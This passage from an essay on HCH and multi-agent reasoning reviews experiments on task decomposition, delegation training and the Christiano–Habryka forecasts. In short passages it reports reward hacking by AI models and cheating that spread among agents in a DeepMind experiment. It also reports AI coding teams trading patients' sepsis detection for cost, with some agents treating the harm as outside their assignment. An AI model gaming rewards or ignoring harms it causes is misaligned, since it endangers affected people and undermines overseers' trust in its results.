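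The individual relays are more informative than the totals. The longest had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made good progress, but one line of code set a value to "false" instead of "true", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The program had become too large for anyone to find the bug in 10 minutes. In another relay, the website rejected the final answer because it was off by one part in a hundred million.

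One player later recalled spending the whole 10 minutes reading a 10-page document of earlier attempts that had no clear next step. The same player got the most done when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, somebody had written that the team needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in 10 minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug, however, usually requires understanding both the problem and the program.

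Players also began to label their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying the notes. A reader of the results suggested making this a rule, so that one player in every few would only organise the notes for the next ones. Software agents now do much the same when they summarise a full context before continuing.

The relay is an example of Ought's iteration, not an HCH tree, because every player could see the original problem and everything written so far. It shows how much of their limited time short-lived reasoners can spend catching up, but it provides little evidence about tree members who get a small, separate question.

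### Judging film reviews in pieces

Ought's later experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), gave people separate questions. It used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

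Each judge saw only one step of an argument and never saw the review. Some read a smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller ones were. Ought then accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim couldn't tell true from false, and their median estimate was 50% for both. The table shows the results with settings that kept false acceptances low. Its top two rows include two extra arguments.

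| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have been right 51% of the time, so judging by pieces worked to some extent. But it isn't clear that the extra level of smaller claims helped, since the last two rows are close and some judges in the last row also had more text to read.

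The figures also depend heavily on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. For the bottom row, the best rule was to reject a claim if almost any judge rated any of its steps below 23%. Two other rules lowered accuracy to 59% and 55%.

One false claim said that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this is spread over many sentences. Ought writes the difficulty as two probabilities, where S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole text:

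P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only q is justified in believing the claim. The other expert could object only by quoting a passage of at most 200 characters, and no passage that short would have resolved the issue.

True claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph describes the small miseries of a woman named Ruth, such as when a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. A reader can tell from the whole paragraph that the critic likes the film, but not from any single sentence in it.

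Ought believed that larger trees and rebuttals that include explanations would help with such cases. Both ideas seem plausible, but this experiment tested neither. The task was also easier than HCH in one way, because the expert who divided the argument had read the whole review. In HCH, whoever divides a task has the same time limit as everyone else.

### One agent or several, with the same number of tokens

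Tests with language models are cheaper to repeat, but they often give systems of several models an unfair advantage. These systems usually write more than a single model does, so they may win because they think more rather than because they divide the work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) removed most of this advantage by giving every system the same thinking-token budget.

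They used two collections of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a row. An example would be asking in which country the director of a certain film was born, and then who led that country in a certain year. One agent got the whole budget and answered in a single call. Five other designs divided it:

- **Sequential.** A planner lists steps, workers carry them out in order and pass messages forward, and a last model writes the answer.
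- **Parallel subtasks.** A planner writes a few roughly independent subtasks, and workers solve them at the same time.
- **Parallel roles.** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all get the full question.
- **Debate.** Two models answer separately and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble.** Several models answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The sequential design is close to Ought's relay, and the design with parallel subtasks is closest to an HCH tree. The averages below cover four models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google on both collections.

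| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% |

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, most of the divided systems did better than the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no model can reason usefully in so little space. The messages between workers may also have helped, since the budget covers only thinking, not the answers workers write. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and used far fewer thinking tokens than the others.

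The design most like HCH scored 4.8 points lower than the single agent at 500 tokens. The gap was similar in the 2023 comparison of ways to answer subquestions, where using separate contexts lowered scores by 4.2 points, though the tasks and models differ.

Some results favored the multi-agent designs. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone on one collection and 66.0% in both the sequential and debate designs. Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface doesn't enforce the budget evenly. In a single call, the model's visible thinking levels off well below the amount requested, whereas several calls together produce more. Gemini models mostly improved when the single agent was asked to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, which suggests that the models had been stopping early.

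A budget of 500 tokens is also tiny, since splitting it among four roles leaves each worker 125 tokens, or fewer than 100 words. An equal budget tests efficiency, while the claim for HCH is that a tree could match a long thinker if it could use as many tokens as it needed. A tree that needed ten times the tokens to match the long thinker would do worse in this test but still support the claim.

### Why messages can't add information

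Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that pass between agents in a divided system. They assume that the messages are computed from C, so M = g(C) for some function g, which may involve chance. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

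where I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, a measure of how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing can lose information about the answer, but it can't create any.

The consequence for errors follows in three steps:

1. Take the best possible way of answering from the messages alone.
2. An agent that has C can write the same messages to itself and then answer in that way, so it makes errors at the same rate.
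3. It may also have better ways of using C. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than that of an agent that has only the messages.

In Hugh's case, C includes the fact that the bridge is 80 years old. If a helper reports only that the cables are strong enough, nobody who reads just that message can tell how old the bridge is. Hugh could have written the same message himself and still known the age.

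The argument is correct, but it is about ideal reasoners, who make the best possible use of the information they have. For such a reasoner, the question "What is 351 × 5019?" already contains all the information about its answer, so neither a trace nor a tree could reduce its uncertainty further. Real models need to write because they can compute only so much in one pass, and mutual information doesn't measure computation.

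The assumption that M comes from C also matters. It holds if the single agent already has everything the other agents use, but fails if a helper reads a document that the single agent never opened, or if the material is too long for one context. In those cases, the helpers can send up information that the single agent didn't have.

Tran and Kiela themselves address one gap between ideal and real models, which is that real models use long contexts imperfectly. They overlook facts in the middle, and irrelevant text distracts them. Let C̃ be the degraded version of the context that a model in effect works with. By the theorem, M still can't hold more information than C, but it may hold more than C̃. Good messages from agents that each read a short, clean piece may then be more useful than one poor reading of the whole. Tran and Kiela predict that the single agent's lead shrinks as its use of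 the context gets worse, and that carefully organised teams sometimes overtake it.

Hiding a user's wrong suggestion or deleting most of a reasoning trace sometimes helped real models, though neither could ever help an ideal reasoner. These results fit this prediction.

### A million moves without a mistake

The best case for tiny, isolated steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models carry out all of them without an error.

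A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves, so it has practically no chance of finishing the task alone. Meyerson's team gave each move to several fresh calls, which saw the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The calls voted, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead. The team also threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model was confused.

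The vote does most of the work. If each call is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that a wrong move gets k votes ahead before the right one does is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance that a given move is wrong is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of at least one wrong move is about 0.1%. This takes at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

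Hubinger's first proof about weak HCH used the same arrangement. Isolation also prevents self-conditioning, because no call can see an old mistake.

But the puzzle suits the method almost perfectly. The positions of the 20 disks fit in a line of text, and a call needs to know nothing else about earlier moves. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so no call had to find one. And voting works only if the right move is the most popular one. If a position misled most calls in the same way, more votes would make the wrong move more likely to win. The result shows that isolated calls can execute a very long plan, but someone or something still has to make the plan, and the relay players got stuck on that part.

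### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a broader comparison from late 2025 by Yubin Kim and colleagues, suggests that whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. It tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and designs. On financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

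Teams whose members never checked each other's work also multiplied errors far more than teams with a coordinator. Once a single agent could do around 45% of a task, adding agents helped little and sometimes hurt. Tran and Kiela cite this work as evidence that teams mostly help weaker models or harder tasks, and that the benefit shrinks as models improve. If that trend holds, the models of late 2026 have less to gain from splitting a given task than those in the study. But they also take on much larger tasks, which may not fit in one context.

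In 2023 most models couldn't read a whole novel at once, and Yapei Chang and colleagues compared two ways around this in *BooookScore*. In the tree method, a model summarises each section separately and then merges the summaries in stages. In the other method, it reads the sections in order and updates a single summary as it goes. The tree gave more coherent summaries, while the running summary kept more detail, which some readers preferred. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so the choice is less pressing for books, but it still matters for archives larger than the model's context.

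A tree therefore does best when the parts hardly affect each other, as with features of a neighbourhood or figures in a company's accounts, and when somebody can tell in advance what each helper needs to know. It also does better when shared context would mislead, or when the material is too long for one model to hold. A chain of short, isolated steps can continue almost indefinitely if a small record captures the state of the work, as it does in the Towers of Hanoi.

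One long context is better when the next step may depend on any part of the earlier work and nobody yet knows which part. This was true of the 41-player program and of the large crosswords that models struggled to solve with a short memory. A real project usually combines such work with tasks that can be handed off. A helper can write a fast test for prime numbers without knowing anything else about the project, but someone has to understand the problem well enough to ask for it.

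## What happens when a reasoning model can call fresh copies of itself?

In most of the multi-agent designs compared so far, researchers decided in advance how many workers to use and what each would see. Newer systems leave these choices to the model, which can keep working in its own trace or hand part of the problem to a fresh copy. Developers train some of these systems on results, and those systems give some evidence about which structure training selects when the model can use either.

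### Spawn and join

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, gave a small model two operations that it can write in the middle of a trace. They tested it on Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on subgoals. Suppose the model has to make 27 from 22, 26, 31 and 53. It could proceed like this:

1. The parent writes "spawn" with a list of messages, one for each child. One message might tell a child to start from 53 − 22 = 31, which leaves 26, 31 and 31.
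2. Each child is the same model in a fresh context that holds only its message. The children work at the same time.
3. A child ends its work by writing "join" and whatever it wants to return. This one returns 31 / 31 = 1 and 26 + 1 = 27. A child that finds nothing returns no solution.
4. The parent continues from its earlier context plus the children's messages, and never sees their false starts.

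Children can't read each other's work before the join. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of the same kind, states this rule formally. This arrangement is close to one level of an HCH tree, though the parent may also do much of the search itself.

The model had 228 million parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens. Pan and colleagues trained it from scratch on 500,000 searches that a puzzle-solving program wrote using both operations. For comparison, they trained an identical model on searches written as one trace.

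| What the two methods have in common | Single trace | Parent and children |
|---|---|---|
| Context of 4,096 tokens per thread | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| About 5 seconds of waiting | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 66.6% | 80.1% |

Each of these comparisons favours the children in a different way. With equal context, the parent and children together can write far more than a single trace. In the timed test, the children ran on additional chips. The bottom row is the fairest comparison, but the single-trace model couldn't write 20,000 tokens in one context, so its score comes from a vote among seven separate traces. With fewer than about 4,000 total tokens, the single trace did better because the parent used some of its budget to organise the children. The results therefore don't contradict Tran and Kiela's finding that one agent usually does at least as well as several with the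 same budget, if that budget fits in its context.

Pan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The average number of children rose from 6.1 to 8.2, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%. But when they made the model use ten children, the maximum, accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it, so the model had learned to call more children, not to divide the puzzle better. Since no thread could exceed 4,096 tokens, calling children was also the main way to search for longer.

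### Rewards for delegating

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, applies the idea to a much larger model. A coordinator can create helpers, called subagents, that can search the web and use other tools. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

Moonshot trained only the coordinator and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as subagents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that training both together would have made it hard to assign credit, since a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its job. In iterated amplification, by contrast, a person decides how to split the question and training improves the helpers.

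The coordinator did tend to fall back on working alone. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse" and describes it as a common failure, but doesn't report how often it happened. To prevent it, the company added two temporary rewards:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, and r_parallel rewards the coordinator for creating subagents. With only these two rewards, the coordinator could earn reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only r_perf counted.

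The amount of parallel work rose throughout training, which suggests that delegation helped once the coordinator had learned to do it. But the conditions favoured delegation. Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. It also limited "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each group. If the coordinator takes one step to start three subagents that need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the total is 51, not 101. A coordinator that did everything itself would therefore reach the limit much sooner. Critical steps are like the waiting time in an HCH tree whose members ask all their questions at once.

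The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. A single agent that discarded its old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so most of the gain on this test did not require helpers. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the model alone, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

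OpenAI seems to have had a similar difficulty. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to tend to work alone. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them.

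In all three cases, the model needed worked examples, temporary rewards or training with other agents to start delegating. A model trained to reason in one long trace doesn't readily switch to reasoning in a tree just because it can call helpers. It may still learn to delegate if one trace is too short or too slow for the task.

### Passing a book without opening it

Some inputs are too long for any single context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep such an input out of the model's context. The software stores it as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than its length and how it begins. The model writes code that opens parts of the input, calls a language model on them and saves the answers in other variables. Only a short excerpt of what the code prints goes into the model's context.

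The variable works much like a pointer to an unread book in strong HCH. The code can also start thousands of calls in a loop, so the model doesn't have to write out each question. In the main experiments, GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the helpers weren't exact copies.

Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the system could use. The table shows GPT-5's scores on two tests. In the first, the model has to find the answer in a collection of 6 to 11 million tokens. The second has only 32,000 tokens, which fit in GPT-5's context, but the model has to compare nearly every pair of entries.

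| System | Finding facts in 1,000 documents | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its context | 0% | 0.1% |
| Input stored as a variable, no calls | 88.0% | 43.9% |
| One level of calls | 91.3% | 58.0% |
| Two levels | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Three levels | 92.0% | 76.0% |

The pointer accounts for nearly all the improvement in finding facts. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored slightly higher, at 94.0%. Further levels of calls helped most when the model had to process almost all of the input.

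More recursion didn't help every model. On questions about large programs, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 66% without calls and 44% with three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues found that it often made mistakes in its code, and that its helpers made the same kind of mistakes.

A model may also need help deciding how to divide a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% with one level of calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also included advice on how to split the problems. On the set's mathematics problems, the calls alone reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the advice raised it to 32.0%. The programmers in Ought's relay had similar trouble finding self-contained tasks to pass on.

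### Ten thousand agents

The largest known case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how its agents were organised. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem, so some looked for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took around 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that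 solution.

Later, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. OpenAI also replaced the model during the run with a version that had been trained further. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started.

Little is public about how the agents worked within a group. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a coordinator, assigned roles, shared files or the length of messages, and it is unclear whether an agent kept its memory for the whole run. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether the agents mostly delegated work down a tree, passed it from one to the next, or all messaged one another.

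The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message per 48,000 tokens on average. R1-Zero's original limit for an entire trace was lower than 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent a message every 20 minutes, though some probably started later.

OpenAI also doesn't know how much the number of agents mattered. Brown credits the underlying model with most of the result and the multi-agent approach with less than 10%. He has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI never ran the expensive comparison with 1,000.

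Other evidence suggests that large teams mainly save time. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but smaller teams caught up given more time. In the usual economic model, N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. If that range held for 10,000 agents, they would make progress only about 100 to 630 times as fast as one.

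A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, reports contrary evidence. On some tests, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time, and only a team finished one of the tasks. It isn't clear yet how common such tasks are.

### Isolated helpers with long traces

| System | Are members isolated? | How large are the messages? | What persists? | How long does a member work? |
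|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and children on Countdown | Yes, until they finish | A partial puzzle or a solution | The parent's context | At most 4,096 tokens |
| Kimi's swarm | Yes, each subagent has its own context | A subtask or selected results | The coordinator's context | Up to 100 steps in the published tests |
| Recursive language model | Yes, a call gets only what the code passes to it | Up to a large piece of the input | Variables, until the system answers | One call, or a series of calls at deeper levels |
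| Navier–Stokes agents | Not within a group | Unknown | Ideas that OpenAI passed on, otherwise unknown | Unknown, at most about 88 hours |

The three systems with published designs isolate their helpers, mainly to save context and time. Kimi's developers also wanted to keep a subagent's intermediate work from contaminating the coordinator's context. None of these designs limits messages enough to give the protection Christiano wanted a low-bandwidth overseer to provide.

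Agents that can message each other freely can pass on bad habits as well as good ideas. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread to other agents, and others began trying to counter it. Isolating the agents would have made it harder for cheating to spread, but it would also have kept them from sharing useful lemmas.

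The biggest difference from HCH is that a member of these newer systems can be a reasoning model that works through a substantial problem in a single long trace. Delegation separates traces from each other but not the steps within a trace, so a helper that starts with a bad assumption can still return a confident conclusion based on it.

The messages also contain much less of the reasoning than they would in a tree of very small steps, so an overseer has to read the helpers' traces as well, if the developer keeps them. The rewards in the Countdown and Kimi experiments depended mostly on results, so nobody had to approve how the model divided a task.

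### A good team member and a bad team

The safety argument for amplification assumes that sensibly combining well-meaning helpers produces a well-meaning system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team.

An experiment compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model. One copy, the manager, split a programming task into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The agents had separate contexts but shared a folder of files. In the basic version, the coders couldn't message each other.

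In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

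Teams tended to sacrifice more patients to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 only about one point lower. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

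Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Some noticed the harm but treated it as outside their assignment. Users often want an agent to stay within its assignment, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

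To check this explanation, the researchers estimated how much of a single agent's advantage remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, the advantage fell 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, and the language model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

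Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but didn't help reliably overall. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't solve the problem either.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. With both measures in place, teams recovered to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task. In the news task, they came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

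A safety lead made it more likely that somebody would test and repair the program. The document hardly changed those behaviours, but it seems to have made the coders' individual decisions more cautious. A similar combination of lead and document worked best when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote business proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. All the models were Anthropic's, so it isn't known whether other companies' models behave the same way.

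Unlike the copies in an HCH tree, the coders on these teams could open each other's files, yet they failed to check the whole program. A copy of Hugh who sees only one subquestion could not check it. Hugh would have to think of asking another copy to test the finished system, and then give that copy the whole system.

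## Did the theory foresee reasoning models?

A reasoning model that calls fresh copies of itself looks much like an HCH tree, but such resemblances are easy to find in hindsight. A fairer test is to compare what people wrote before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 with what has happened since.

### The 2023 exchange

The best record is a discussion from summer 2023. On 31 July, Christiano published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which argues that researchers should share what they know about the abilities and limits of AI systems. Part of the argument is about language model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools and further model calls. Christiano considered them an unusually safe way to build capable AI because people can understand the steps and the messages between them.

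Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and both made forecasts. The forecasts appear in a copy of the comments archived in June 2024, so neither could have revised them after seeing o1. Both were open to betting, but they agreed on no terms in the comments, so anyone who scores the forecasts has to decide what counts as correct.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka | Evidence by late 2026 |
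|---|---|---|---|
| Will written reasoning pull further ahead of snap answers? | Yes | No, internal reasoning will take over | Yes until early 2026, unclear since |
| Will handing subtasks to fresh contexts help as much as chain of thought? | 50% | Doubtful | No on ordinary tasks, open on very large ones |
| Will end-to-end training make a big difference? | No, at most a marginal one | Yes | Yes |
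| Will models trained this way still use steps that look human? | Yes | Less and less | Mostly yes, but less than in 2025 |
| Will written reasoning become less faithful? | Yes, on questions of a fixed difficulty | Yes | Probably on questions of a fixed difficulty, mixed overall |

### Snap answers and written reasoning

Christiano expected a growing gap between a model's snap judgments and its answers after a chain of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. By this measure, Christiano was right if time horizons have grown faster with written reasoning than without it.

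*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks. The models had to answer without chain of thought (CoT), meaning without writing any reasoning first. Their time horizon doubled about every 373 days and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. For software tasks with written reasoning, METR had found a doubling time of 182 days. At these rates, the time horizon would grow about 8-fold in three years without written reasoning and about 65-fold with it.

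The two rates began to diverge after GPT-4, which came out a few months before the forecast. Ward and colleagues explain that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. The rates differ in the direction Christiano expected, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and because the 95% interval for the first doubling time, 167 to 691 days, includes METR's figure.

GPT-6 Astra complicates this result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run of 37 of the task sets in September 2026. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, so the tasks were too easy to show its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19, and their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. When a commenter questioned the assumption, the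 researchers replied that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail very long tasks, but they agreed that the lack of such tasks is a big limitation. The task sets that still gave a usable estimate had a median horizon of two or three minutes, though this leaves out everything that is easy for Astra.

If the guess is right, the horizon without writing grew at least fivefold between April and September 2026. The earlier trend had pointed to about 25 minutes in 2030. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons with written reasoning have lately grown about tenfold a year, or less than threefold over five months. The ratio between the two horizons may therefore have shrunk in 2026 for the first time since the forecast. Settling this would require measuring Astra with and without written reasoning on the same tasks.

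### Fresh contexts for subtasks

Christiano gave a 50% chance that "context-hiding decomposition", which gives a fresh reasoner only its own subtask, would obviously improve performance by an amount comparable to chain of thought. That design makes this the forecast closest to HCH.

For the theory to count as right, splitting a question across separate contexts should help about as much as written reasoning does. That is a demanding standard, since o1 solved about six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. Splitting has not produced a similar gain on questions that fit into one context. Separate contexts lowered accuracy in the 2023 comparison, and a single agent usually did at least as well as a divided system with the same token budget. Splitting has helped more on tasks that strain a model's context. When GPT-5 had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a long list, calls to fresh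 models raised its score by 32 points.

Christiano had also said that he had no strong view on more complex decompositions "unless context length is a serious limitation", which is roughly where they have helped. His forecast has not come true so far for ordinary tasks, but he set no deadline, so it could still come true for projects that take many contexts to finish.

Habryka said he had long been looking for a task, other than a contrived one, on which handing off subproblems worked better than good prompting, and hadn't found any. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using several model calls with different jobs. Its developers had shown that removing some of these parts made it worse. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected what outsiders could do without access to the model's training. He guessed that OpenAI would solve the same problem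 mostly with reinforcement learning, and that any scaffolding (the hand-written program around the model) would be simpler and matter less.

This described o1 well, thirteen months before its release. It fits the models of 2026 less well, because companies now train models to call helpers, and the helpers improve the results somewhat. But reinforcement learning teaches the model when to call them, as Habryka would have expected.

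### Training on results

End-to-end optimisation trains a whole process on its final result, without judging the parts separately. Christiano guessed that it would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents work, probably a smaller one than RLHF made, the training on human ratings that turned language models into chatbots. Habryka's best guess was that developers would do more of it and that it would make a big difference, though he wasn't very confident.

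Christiano would be right if such training improved models only slightly. But R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold with a reward that depended almost entirely on the final answer, which is more than a slight improvement by any reasonable scoring rule. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the year's major new stage of training. *METR Time Horizons* also links the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, and predicts that progress will slow once this training uses a sizable share of all computing power.

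The clearest result in the exchange went against Christiano. Habryka's objection was about reinforcement learning on whole tasks in general, and he also expected developers to train agents in complicated, game-like environments. Developers have since done both. One possible defence is that Christiano was thinking of agents assembled from several model calls, while R1-Zero writes a single trace, but this doesn't answer Habryka's broader objection.

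The mistake also affected a safety claim in the post. Christiano wrote that agents could perhaps become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, because a person would rate each of their steps highly. That reasoning holds only if developers don't train heavily on results. "As useful as people" is vague, but on most readings the reward hacking came first. DeepSeek reported it in January 2025, when its models were still far from replacing most professionals, and all five leading models that AISI tested in 2026 sometimes cheated.

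### Steps that look human

Christiano expected that if developers trained models on results anyway, the models would still use reasoning steps that people can at least superficially understand, break tasks into comprehensible pieces, and work with tools through the interfaces that people use. This forecast would have been wrong if reasoning traces had turned into gibberish, or if agents had replaced code, files and web searches with interfaces of their own.

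Neither has happened. DeepSeek showed R1-Zero no worked solutions during its reinforcement learning, yet the model wrote recognisable algebra and stopped to reconsider. Karpathy says models trained this way develop strategies that look like "reasoning" to humans. There are signs of drift, however, such as the clipped phrases in GPT-5.5's traces. According to a note by the writer Doug Belshaw, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis during long training runs, then return to normal language when they answered people.

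The word "superficially" makes this forecast easier to satisfy, because a trace can look human even if the model does part of the work in another way. In 2023 Christiano thought that models could use chain of thought almost entirely because they had copied human reasoning. He contrasted this with learning new strategies through reinforcement learning and with using filler tokens, which are meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, that gives a model more room to compute before it answers.

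He was right about the models of the time. Earlier studies had found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but more recent ones do benefit from it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Astra, which solves 77% of a similar set without writing any reasoning, gained about 12 points when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 500. Counting to 500 before answering doesn't make a person better at algebra, so the models are using text in a way that has no obvious human counterpart.

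### Less faithful, or not written at all

Habryka predicted that chain of thought would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano expected the same for questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer them without writing out its reasoning.

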